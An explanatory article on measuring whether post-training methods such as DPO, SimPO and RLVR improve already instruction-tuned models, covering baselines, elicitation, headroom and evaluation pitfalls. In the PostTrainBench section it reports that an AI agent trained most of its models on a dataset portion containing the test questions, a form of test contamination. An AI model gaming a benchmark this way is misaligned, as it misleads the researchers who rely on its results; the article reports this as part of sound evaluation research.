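# Testing whether an alignment method improves an already instruction-tuned model

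## What it means for a method to add value

Post-training is everything a developer does to a language model after it has learned to predict text. It turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. An alignment method is a post-training procedure meant to bring a model's behaviour closer to what people want from it. Many published methods start with a model that already follows instructions. Researchers apply the new procedure, run a test and report a higher score. But the procedure may not have caused the increase, which could also come from extra training data, a prompt that happens to suit the new model, a weak comparison or luck.

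The *starting model* is the exact checkpoint (saved set of weights) to which researchers apply the method under test, and the *treated model* is the result. A *gain* is the treated model's score minus a stated comparison model's score on the same evaluation. The comparison model has to be stated because the gain depends on which one is used, and some are much easier to outscore than others.

### The training stages

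Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The developer trains a network to predict the next fragment of text over trillions of fragments, and most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. The resulting *pretrained model* continues text, which doesn't always mean answering a question. Given "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. How long is the journey?", it may reply, or it may continue with more exercises, as a schoolbook would. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes such models as unstable when asked directly, so it puts three worked examples before each question.

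Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. It still uses next-token prediction, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, but on pairs of prompts and good responses. After SFT, the model replies to the train question in a sentence and stops.

Preference optimisation usually comes next. It trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. Suppose one reply gives "1 hour 35 minutes" with the subtraction shown, and another buries the same figure in four paragraphs. Raters pick the short one, and training makes answers like it more likely. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

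In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades answers that the model writes. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named the method and placed it after SFT and preference optimisation. The program checks whether the final figure is 95 minutes and rewards only correct answers. The model then gets such subtractions right more often. It must already get some right, because reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reward ones it never makes (*What Broke & Why*, 2026).

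An *instruction-tuned model* is one that has gone through some of this, usually the version its developer releases as "instruct" or "chat". You can't tell from the label which stages were used. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes instruct models trained with SFT and then online preference optimisation, in which a reward model ranks two new answers from the model being trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning against a reward model instead of preference optimisation.

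The division of labour between stages is also less clean than the train example suggests. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the checkpoint from each stage of a fully open model family and scored them all. These are the figures for the 7-billion-parameter instruct model, each an average of three evaluation runs:

| Test | After SFT | After preference optimisation | After RLVR |
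|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, scored by a judge model) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |

Preference optimisation raised the mathematics score by 14.5 points, almost twice what RLVR added afterwards. One likely reason is that, for some of the pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a very small model, so those pairs differed in competence as well as style. RLVR also reduced factual recall somewhat.

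### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the standard form of preference optimisation and the usual rival for new methods. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training minimises this quantity:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}
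$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the starting model. Their ratio, $\rho(y)$, measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference between the two logarithms to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the preferred answer wins. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all pairs.

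The constant $\beta$ comes from RLHF, where it sets the penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues worked out which model would be optimal under that penalised objective, then rearranged the equation to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. Subtracting the rejected answer's reward from the preferred answer's cancels a term that depends only on the prompt. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model has to move from the reference before the loss levels off.

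At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls only to about 0.626. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly.

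A falling DPO loss is not evidence of a better model. The loss depends on how the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers change relative to the reference model, so it can fall while both become less likely, provided the rejected one drops further. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, examined training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by this relative measure. In almost half of them, the model still gave the rejected answer the higher average likelihood per token. They were proposing a replacement for DPO, so they had a reason to look for this mismatch, but it is possible under the definition of the loss.

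### Two meanings of "base model"

Much of the literature uses "base model" to mean a pretrained model, but elsewhere it means whatever model the fine-tuning started from. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation uses the second sense in its "base_model" field, where the example entry is Zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model that has already been post-trained. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, labels the scores of Qwen 2.5 Instruct "Base Model". Meng and colleagues call one of their two set-ups "Base", although its preference optimisation starts from a pretrained model that they had first put through SFT themselves.

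"15 points over base" could mean 15 points over the pretrained model or over the instruction-tuned model that the method started from. Using *pretrained model* and *starting model* instead of "base" avoids the ambiguity.

### Three claims and three subtractions

Papers tend to run together three claims: that the treated model beats its starting model, that the method beats a rival method, and that it beats what one could have had without any training. Each is a different subtraction. Let $S(m,p)$ be the score of model $m$ on a fixed set of questions under procedure $p$, which covers the prompt, any worked examples in it, the sampling settings and the rule for extracting the answer. Let $M_0$ be the starting model, $M_T$ the treated model, and $M_R$ the result of applying a rival method to the same starting model. Then

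$$
G_{\text{start}} = S(M_T,p) - S(M_0,p)
$$

$$
G_{\text{rival}} = S(M_T,p) - S(M_R,p)
$$

$$
G_{\text{untrained}} = \max_{p} S(M_T,p) - \max_{p} S(M_0,p)
$$

A positive $G_{\text{start}}$ means only that the new data, extra training steps and changed objective together raised the model's score under procedure $p$. It is not grounds for attributing the gain to the method's one novel component.

A positive $G_{\text{rival}}$ is a reason to choose this method over that rival, on that starting model and with the tuning that each received. It can be much smaller than the gain over the starting model. Meng and colleagues started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scored 26.0 on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Their method, SimPO, raised the score to 44.7, and DPO raised it to 40.3. SimPO gained 18.7 points over the starting model and DPO gained 14.3,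 so the evidence for choosing SimPO over DPO is the 4.4-point difference.

$G_{\text{untrained}}$ helps determine whether to train at all. It is measured with each model using the best procedure anyone has found for it, chosen on questions outside the test. Getting better answers from unchanged weights is called *elicitation*, and it also serves as a control. A better prompt could always overturn a positive result, because the best procedure found so far may not be the best possible.

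Suppose a team fine-tunes an instruction-tuned model to answer questions about rental contracts, and its score rises from 52 to 61. A colleague then adds two worked answers to the prompt and gets 68 from the starting model. With the same prompt, the fine-tuned model gets 63. $G_{\text{start}}$ is +9 under the original prompt, so the team can truthfully report that training improved the model. But $G_{\text{untrained}}$ is −5, so it would be false to claim that the method beats what was available without training.

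One line of algebra explains how both can hold. Let $H(m)$ be the points that procedure $p$ hides, meaning the model's best score minus its score under $p$. Then

$$
G_{\text{start}} = G_{\text{untrained}} + H(M_0) - H(M_T)
$$

In the contract example, that is 9 = −5 + 16 − 2. With the original prompt, the starting model scored 16 points below its ability and the treated model only 2 points below, and this 14-point difference looked like improvement.

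Li's experiments contain a real and more extreme case. They apply several methods to Qwen 2.5 Instruct models and test them on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. With strict extraction, which accepts an answer only in the prescribed format, the 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.69% and rose to 18.04% after SFT. With a flexible rule that tolerates other formats, the starting model scored 62.93% and the SFT model 44.28%. SFT's gain of 7.35 points under the strict rule becomes a loss of 18.65 when each model is scored by the rule that gives it the higher score. Under the flexible rule SFT also beat DPO (42.91%) and SimPO (40.56%), so one could report that a method beat two others when it had made the model worse. These are single training runs in one model family. Two DPO runs at this size differed by about four points under the strict rule, which makes the order of the three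 methods uncertain but casts little doubt on a gap of 18.

### Why an instruction-tuned start is the harder test

A method can improve a pretrained model a great deal just by teaching it to answer the question and stop, which almost any sensible training does. An instruction-tuned model has mostly learned this already, so a gain has fewer trivial explanations. Li gives this as the reason for starting from Instruct checkpoints, which separates the effect of the algorithm from the gap between pretrained and instruction-tuned models.

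Starting from a developer's instruct model is a harder test, but it doesn't always produce a smaller gain. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, SimPO gained 20.1 points on the Llama model that Meng and colleagues had put through SFT themselves and 11.5 on the developer's Instruct release. On AlpacaEval 2, it gained 15.8 on their own SFT model and 18.7 on the Instruct release. The training data confounds this comparison, because they built the preference pairs from the starting model's own answers for the Instruct models and used a ready-made dataset for the others. The gain also depends on how much room for improvement the starting model has on a given benchmark (its headroom). A released instruct model can still fail badly at one particular answer format, as the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model does, and training on that format then gives an easy gain.

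The other difficulty is that outsiders seldom know what the developer has already done. Meng and colleagues call their Instruct set-up more opaque, and note that the released checkpoints might have had SFT alone or the full RLHF pipeline. Lambert and colleagues wrote that, as of November 2024, no model in the top 50 of a leading public chat ranking had released its post-training data. Disclosure has probably got worse since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, reports that the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year and that training data is among the most opaque areas. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

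Even a fairly measured gain is hard to interpret when the model's training history is unknown. If DPO raises such a model's score, it may have taught something new, continued a stage the developer cut short, or undone a side effect of a later stage. The published stages of Olmo 3 at least let a researcher choose a starting model with a documented history, although its pretrained model had already seen instruction data late in pretraining. Nobody outside the company can measure what the developer's own post-training contributed to Qwen 3 32B because, as Ettinger and colleagues note, the developer never released the pretrained version.

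## Choosing the models to compare

Researchers testing an alignment method have to pick a model to apply it to, and usually some outside models to compare the result with. They commonly get the starting model in one of two ways. They can run SFT on a pretrained model themselves, so they know every example it saw between pretraining and the alignment method. Or they can download a developer's instruction-tuned release, which is usually a much better model but one whose training history they can't inspect.

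### A home-made start or a developer's release

Meng and colleagues used both options in the experiments that introduced SimPO, and other teams have since copied parts of their design. SimPO does without DPO's reference model. Its loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}
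$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so $a(y)$ is the answer's average log-probability per token. The reward is this average, scaled by $\beta$, and training pushes the preferred answer's reward above the rejected one's by a margin $\gamma$.

In their Base set-up, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraChat-200k, a public set of conversations. They then applied each preference method using UltraFeedback, a public set of ready-made preference pairs. In the Instruct set-up, they started from the instruction-tuned models released by Meta and Mistral AI. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge model's bias toward long answers.

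| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: start | DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: start | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, home-made SFT | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| Mistral 7B, home-made SFT | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 |

The two kinds of starting model perform very differently. DPO added 12 points to the home-made Llama model's score on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO added nearly 16, yet both results were below the score of Meta's release without further training. With Mistral, SimPO overtook the original release but DPO did not. A method can therefore greatly improve a home-made model and still produce something worse than the model already available for free. This matters a great deal to someone who wants a good model, but little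 to a researcher studying loss functions.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point, because the two set-ups also used different preference data. For the Instruct models, Meng and colleagues sampled five new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from the starting model. A small reward model called PairRM scored the five, and the highest and lowest became the preferred and rejected answers. They did this so that the training pairs would resemble what the model writes. Meng and colleagues attribute the higher Instruct results to both the better starting models and the better pairs. Separating these effects would take four runs per method, with each starting model trained once on the ready-made pairs and once on pairs built from its own answers, but they ran only two of the four.

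Their later experiment gives some idea of how much the data matters. They started again from Llama 3 8B Instruct but replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM. DPO's score rose from 40.3 to 48.2 and SimPO's from 44.7 to 53.7. They also changed SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so its gain may not come entirely from the better labels. Even so, both methods gained 8 or 9 points, about twice SimPO's original lead over DPO.

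Meng and colleagues conclude from the same experiment that a strong starting model and good preference data make the differences between algorithms smaller. Their numbers support this only in part. SimPO had led DPO by 2.6 points on the raw win rate, which ignores length, and the two now tie at 47.5. But SimPO's lead on the length-controlled rate grew from 4.4 to 5.5. The Arena-Hard results in the table above are better evidence for the conclusion. SimPO leads DPO there by 7.5 points from the home-made Llama start but by only 1.2 from Meta's release, and for Mistral the lead shrinks from 6.2 to 4.7. A new method that beats DPO comfortably from a home-made start may therefore be about level with it from a released one, which tests from the home-made start alone would not show.

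### What happened when others copied the design

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, broke about ten variants of DPO into their components and tested which components help. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct as their only starting model, partly because so many people use it and partly to avoid the uncertainty of an imperfect SFT stage. The second reason is a good one, because if researchers do their own SFT badly, any later method can easily improve the score by making up for it, and the final score won't reveal that this happened. But results can differ between model families, so a single starting model is a narrow basis for general advice, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

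*Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives a weaker reason for dropping the Base set-up. The paper tests UIDPO, a variant of SimPO that rewards a particular pattern in how information is spread over an answer, and leaves out the home-made starting models because Instruct models always scored higher in the SimPO experiments. But a higher final score doesn't make a starting model a better test. Dropping Base removed the only starting models with a known post-training history, which were also the ones where SimPO and DPO had differed most on Arena-Hard.

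Li and Xu also trained Mistral 7B Instruct on answers written by Llama 3 8B Instruct. In the original Instruct set-up, each model learned from its own answers, so the Mistral half of their study has the same name but lacks the design's main feature. Li and Xu point this out and accept it because it affects both methods. It may not affect them equally, though.

Everyone who uses a popular release can start from exactly the same weights, but scores still aren't reliably comparable across papers. Llama 3 8B Instruct has a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of 26.0 in the SimPO paper and 22.92 in RainbowPO. When Li and Xu retrained SimPO with its published settings, they got 51.9, while Meng and colleagues had reported 53.7. UIDPO scored 49.0, so it trails SimPO by 2.9 points using Li and Xu's result or by 4.7 using the original one. Rerunning the starting model and the competing models is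 safer than copying their scores from an earlier table.

Copying is even riskier when the labels are ambiguous. Several RainbowPO tables have a row called "Base model" with a score of 41.88. This is Llama 3 8B Instruct after three epochs of DPO, not a pretrained model or the starting model. Zhao and colleagues use it as the baseline to which they add their components. The final RainbowPO model scores 51.66, which is 9.8 points above that baseline and 28.7 above the starting model.

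### Documented checkpoints

A third option is to start from the SFT checkpoint of an open project such as Olmo 3, which avoids the worst problems of the other two. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 instruct model scored 21.8 on AlpacaEval 2. The comparison is rough because the evaluation settings differ from those in the SimPO experiments, but this score is much closer to that of Meta's release than to the 6.2 of the Llama base model fine-tuned for those experiments. Starting from this checkpoint therefore tests whether a method can improve a competent assistant, and the checkpoint's training data is public.

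The project that released such a checkpoint has usually also published a preference-optimised model trained from it. A team can therefore apply its own method to the SFT checkpoint and compare the result with the project's model. Because the recipe is public, the team can also rerun the later training stages on the model its method produces. If a score rises suspiciously, the team can search the earlier training data for the test questions.

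The drawback of open checkpoints is that they come in few families and sizes. A gain on one may also fail to carry over to the releases that most people use, whose developers may already have done something similar to the method under test. If the budget allows two starting models, a documented SFT checkpoint and a widely used release make a good pair. The researcher should build the preference data the same way for both, or the comparison will have the same flaw as comparing Base against Instruct.

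### Headroom

A model that already gets 95% on a benchmark has only 5 points of headroom, however good the method is. To compare gains from different starting points, one can divide by the headroom, with $S_{\max}$ as the best score that the benchmark allows:

$$
g = \frac{S(M_T,p) - S(M_0,p)}{S_{\max} - S(M_0,p)}
$$

Meng and colleagues also applied SimPO to Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's instruction-tuned release, using the stronger reward model. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 51.1 to 72.4. With the same reward model, Llama 3 8B Instruct's score rose from 26.0 to 53.7. Llama gained more points (27.7 against 21.3), but Gemma closed more of the gap between its starting score and 100 (44% against 37%).

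Neither ranking is the correct one, so it's better to report the starting score next to the gain in points. Dividing by headroom treats the last points before the ceiling as no harder to win than the first, which is rarely true. The ceiling is also nominal here, since a score of 100 would mean beating GPT-4 Turbo on every prompt with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Percentage increases are worse. SimPO took the home-made Mistral model from 1.3 to 16.6 on Arena-Hard, a rise of almost 1,200% that mostly reflects how low it started.

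A stronger starting model can also lose more ability in training. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, Meta's release fell from 68.7 to 49.8 after DPO and to 50.7 after SimPO. The home-made Llama model fell from 46.3 to 38.7 and 31.5. Meng and colleagues suspect that one cause was the wrong chat template in the evaluation, so the true losses may be smaller. They later found that a lower learning rate preserved more of the arithmetic ability but slightly lowered chat scores. Both methods would have looked successful if the study had measured only chat.

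The practical step is to score the starting model on every candidate benchmark before training, and to drop those that can't show an improvement. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, used a similar filter when they collected 281 tasks on which AI systems could practise training other models. They ran a small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, and a much stronger one, GPT-5-mini, on each task, and discarded the task if the two scores were less than 10 points apart, both above 80%, or both below 20%. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but a test that can't separate those two models is unlikely to detect a modest improvement in one of them. Benchmarks on which the starting model is already excellent are still useful for checking whether training has damaged it.

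### Whether a gain survives later training

Developers train models in stages, and a later stage can undo what an earlier one achieved. In Olmo 3, RLVR reduced factual recall by more than preference optimisation had increased it. So if a method belongs in the middle of a pipeline, its score straight afterwards may change by the end of training.

Conventional supervised fine-tuning (SFT) computes its loss only on the answer. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt and the answer separate loss weights between 0 and 1. They tried 35 combinations of weights on every pairing of five pretrained models and three datasets, for a total of 525 training runs. The best weighting for each pairing gave an average relative gain of 6.55% over conventional SFT across five benchmarks.

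They then trained all 525 models with DPO. The average gain fell to 2.44% if they kept the weighting that had looked best before DPO, but was 8.01% if they picked the best weighting again from the scores after DPO.

Someone who has to settle the SFT recipe before running the later stages should expect something like the 2.44%. The 8.01% comes from comparing the best of 35 entries with a single conventional one, so it would be positive even if the weights did nothing and the scores varied only by chance. The same is true of the original 6.55%. DPO may therefore have removed part of a real improvement in the fall from 6.55% to 2.44%, or part of the original improvement may have been due to chance. Retraining the winning and conventional weightings with new seeds and scoring them again before DPO would help distinguish these explanations.

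Some individual results also look odd. The largest gain after DPO, 29%, came from Llama 3 8B trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples. DPO lowered the conventional model's average from 45.5 to 28.9. The best weighted model scored 37.4 after DPO, well below what either approach had scored before it. The next largest gain, 27%, also came from training on LIMA, and DPO had again made the conventional model worse. Without these two cases, the average gain is 4.9% instead of 8.01%. A relative gain can grow because the comparison model scored much worse, so a survival test should report the absolute scores of both models before and after the later stage.

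Starting from a finished release avoids most of this, since no further training stage is planned. The gain is then an improvement over the developer's complete pipeline, and it lasts until somebody trains the model again.

### Outside models of other sizes

Papers often add a few well-known models to the results table to give readers a sense of scale, but these rows are less informative about the method than they seem.

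Outscoring a smaller instruction-tuned model is the weakest evidence that an alignment method helps. If an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the method outscores another developer's 3-billion-parameter model, the starting model probably did too. The trained model could still score higher if the method had no effect or did harm.

Matching a larger model is more suggestive, because the treated model is at a disadvantage in size, but it can happen even when the method has no effect. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 44.7 after SimPO, ahead of Llama 3 70B Instruct at 34.4 and Claude 3 Opus at 40.5. In the same table, the untreated Gemma-2-9B-it scored 51.1. Applying an ineffective method to Gemma would therefore have produced a 9-billion-parameter model that beat a 70-billion-parameter one by almost 17 points. Gemma came from a different developer, was released later and was trained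 on different data, and any of these differences can outweigh size on a given benchmark.

Answer length can matter too, because the compute a model uses for an answer is roughly proportional to its parameter count times the number of tokens it writes. An 8-billion-parameter model that reasons for 9,000 tokens uses about as much compute as a 70-billion-parameter model that replies in 1,000. Length doesn't affect the SimPO comparison, since the two Llama models wrote answers of similar length. In a comparison involving models trained to reason at length before answering, the difference in compute could explain the whole result.

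The best-known comparison across model sizes comes from *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, the OpenAI model family that made RLHF standard. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Part of the difference was due to elicitation. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The result established the value of post-training, but it is little evidence of how much a new method can add to a model that has already been post-trained.

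Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, proposed a more careful way to express a gain in terms of scale, which they called the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the factor by which one would have to multiply the starting model's training compute to get the same improvement without the method. From published results, they estimated that this factor was more than 5 for most of the enhancements they surveyed and more than 20 for some. Their survey covered prompting and tool use as well as training.

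If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, two sizes of one model family are enough for a rough estimate:

$$
\text{CEG} = \left(\frac{C_L}{C_S}\right)^{G_{\text{start}}/(S_L - S_S)}
$$

Here $C_L$ and $C_S$ are the training compute of the larger and smaller models, and $S_L$ and $S_S$ are their scores without the method. Meta trained Llama 3 8B and 70B on roughly the same amount of text, so their compute differs by a factor of about 70/8, or 8.75. On AlpacaEval 2, the Instruct versions score 8.4 points apart. A method that raised the smaller model's score by half that gap, 4.2 points, would have a compute-equivalent gain of $8.75^{0.5}$, or about 3. DPO added 14.3 points, for a compute-equivalent gain of about 40, and SimPO added 18.7 points, for a gain of about 125.

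The last two figures are unreliable because both treated models score higher than the 70B model, so the calculation extrapolates far beyond the only two points that define the line. AlpacaEval 2 also rewards the style of an answer, which in this family improved slowly with size and quickly with preference optimisation. The line is therefore shallow, which makes the factors very large. On GSM8K, the same SimPO model lost 18 points, and its compute-equivalent gain there is below 1. The measure is informative when the treated model's score falls between those of two untreated models from the same family, and then only for that benchmark.

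### A narrow target against a general assistant

The developer's own instruction-tuned version of a model is a natural outside comparison, because it has the same size and the same pretraining. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used it as the standard for judging models trained by AI agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own. An agent got one of four small pretrained models, one of seven benchmarks to improve it on, one GPU and ten hours. The rules forbade training on test questions or handing in a different model, and a judge model checked for both. Submissions that failed the check received the pretrained model's score.

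The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 23.2%, while the official instruction-tuned models averaged 51.1%. Later systems have come closer. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a group of cooperating agents that picks strategies from a library of training papers and changes one component at a time. The group reached 39.0%, compared with 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex tool. Gao and colleagues measured 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a weaker GPU, though they gave the agents extra guidance and pre-downloaded datasets. The table gives the details, with scores averaged over the four pretrained models.

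| Benchmark | Pretrained | Pretrained, with worked examples | Opus 4.6 | TrainExplorer | Official instruct models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
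| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The early agents' gains look less impressive next to the second column of scores. A few worked examples in the prompt raise the pretrained models' average from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training. The average weights each benchmark by the inverse of the gap between the pretrained and official models, so function calling accounts for about 5.5 of the 15.7 points that Opus 4.6 added. Another 3.8 points come from GPQA, where Opus 4.6 raised the average score from 8.5% to 25.5%, but random guessing among the four options would give 25%. Without function calling, the best agent's models do slightly worse overall than untrained models with examples in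 the prompt. TrainExplorer's result is more substantial because it beats the prompted models by a wide margin on every benchmark.

Function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly formatted command for another program, is the one benchmark where agents regularly beat the developers. Rank and colleagues highlight Gemma-3-4B, which GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's official version. However, that agent trained three of the four pretrained models on a portion of the public dataset that is labelled "train" but contains the test questions. The 89% presumably comes from a run that the judge passed, but they concede that the judge can make mistakes. The general finding doesn't depend on this run, because TrainExplorer and GPT-5.6 Sol both average over 90% on the same benchmark.

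The agents submit a separate model for each benchmark, trained for that benchmark alone, while Google's official release is a single model that also has to hold conversations, write code and decline dangerous requests. An agent that spends ten hours on one output format can produce a model that beats a general assistant at that format, so these results don't show that the agents are better at post-training than Google. The fair test of the agent's recipe would be to apply it to the official Gemma model as well, then measure whether function calling still improves and how the rest of its behavior changes.

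Scoring rules can obscure the same distinction. A shorter version of the benchmark, which Gao and colleagues also use, gives 0 for matching the pretrained model and 1 for matching the official one, then raises any lower score to 0 and reduces any higher score to 1. A specialist that beats the official model by 20 points therefore gets the same score as one that equals it, and a model that training made worse gets the same score as the original pretrained model. The scale also changes the figures, so the agent that Gao and colleagues trained scores 53.3 on the short version, as a percentage, and 29.95 on the full one.

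*MMPostTrainBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close to the fair test by having agents start from an instruction-tuned model. Six agents tried to improve Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, which handles images, sound and video, on eight tasks, with eight GPUs and up to 24 hours per attempt. Of the 48 combinations of agent and task, 25 scored below the starting model on average. The best agent gained 0.73 points over the eight tasks. One of the six agents, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had added almost 29 points to the pretrained models in PostTrainBench.

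The tasks are different and the model is much larger, so headroom may not explain the whole difference. But a 29-point gain over a pretrained model does not predict how much the same agent can improve an instruction-tuned one. Liu and colleagues also tested a sample of the submitted models on two kinds of task that the agent had not been asked to improve, and some had become worse at them.

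## Measuring the starting model correctly

A mistake that lowers only the starting model's score by ten points adds ten points to the measured gain. The best-documented case is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model specialised in mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* reports that, before any further training, it scores about 49% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports 64.3% for the same weights, and two other research projects got 63.6% and 64.8%. The 64.3% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of half a point, so chance is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap. Differences in how each group ran the model and marked its answers are a more likely cause.

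### Settings that lower a score

A chat template is the fixed text that software puts around a conversation, including markers that open the user's turn and the model's reply. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that in instruction tuning the text after the reply marker is always an example of a successful response. If an evaluation script leaves out the template, the model loses this cue and tends to continue the question, invent another message from the user or keep writing after the answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores fell without the template, most of all for instruction-tuned models. A pretrained model has never seen those markers used this way, and Qwen2.5-Math may do better with the question alone.

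The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, is easier to overlook because many templates insert a default one. Lyu (2026) notes in *Same Answer, New Box* that the default for Qwen2.5-Math-7B asks for the final answer inside an answer box (the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`). A test script that substitutes its own system prompt removes this request without warning. The share of boxed answers then drops, and printing the full text sent to the model for a question or two usually reveals the cause.

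Adding worked examples to the prompt, called few-shot examples, can show how much a bare question underestimates a model's ability. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a single example raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500 without any training. One example can't have taught the model that much mathematics. The paper also found that about 20% of the model's replies ended in repetition, compared with about 2% for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, so many replies may never have reached a usable answer. The example in the prompt was the problem also used for one-example training, and an arbitrary problem might help less.

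Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely one. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and accuracy varied by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures generally gave better but less stable scores. Changing top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, moved accuracy by up to 8 points. A bad temperature seldom makes a single reply look wrong, so the error shows only when someone tries several values and averages repeated runs at each.

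An output limit that is too low is the easiest fault to spot, because replies stop mid-sentence at exactly the maximum length. The published scores of the models that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed were obtained with limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. A low limit favours any method that shortens answers, such as L1, which trains a reasoning model to keep its output short. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the two L1 models scored 24.4% and 27.7% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, against 28.7% for their starting model. With a limit of 3,000, they might have easily outscored it, because the script would have cut off more of the starting model's answers.

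### Answers that the extractor misses

Most benchmarks of this kind use a small program, the answer extractor, to find the final answer in a reply. If training changes where a model writes its answer, the model's score can rise even though its answers are the same. Lyu measured this effect on released pairs of models, each consisting of a pretrained model and the same model after RLVR on mathematics.

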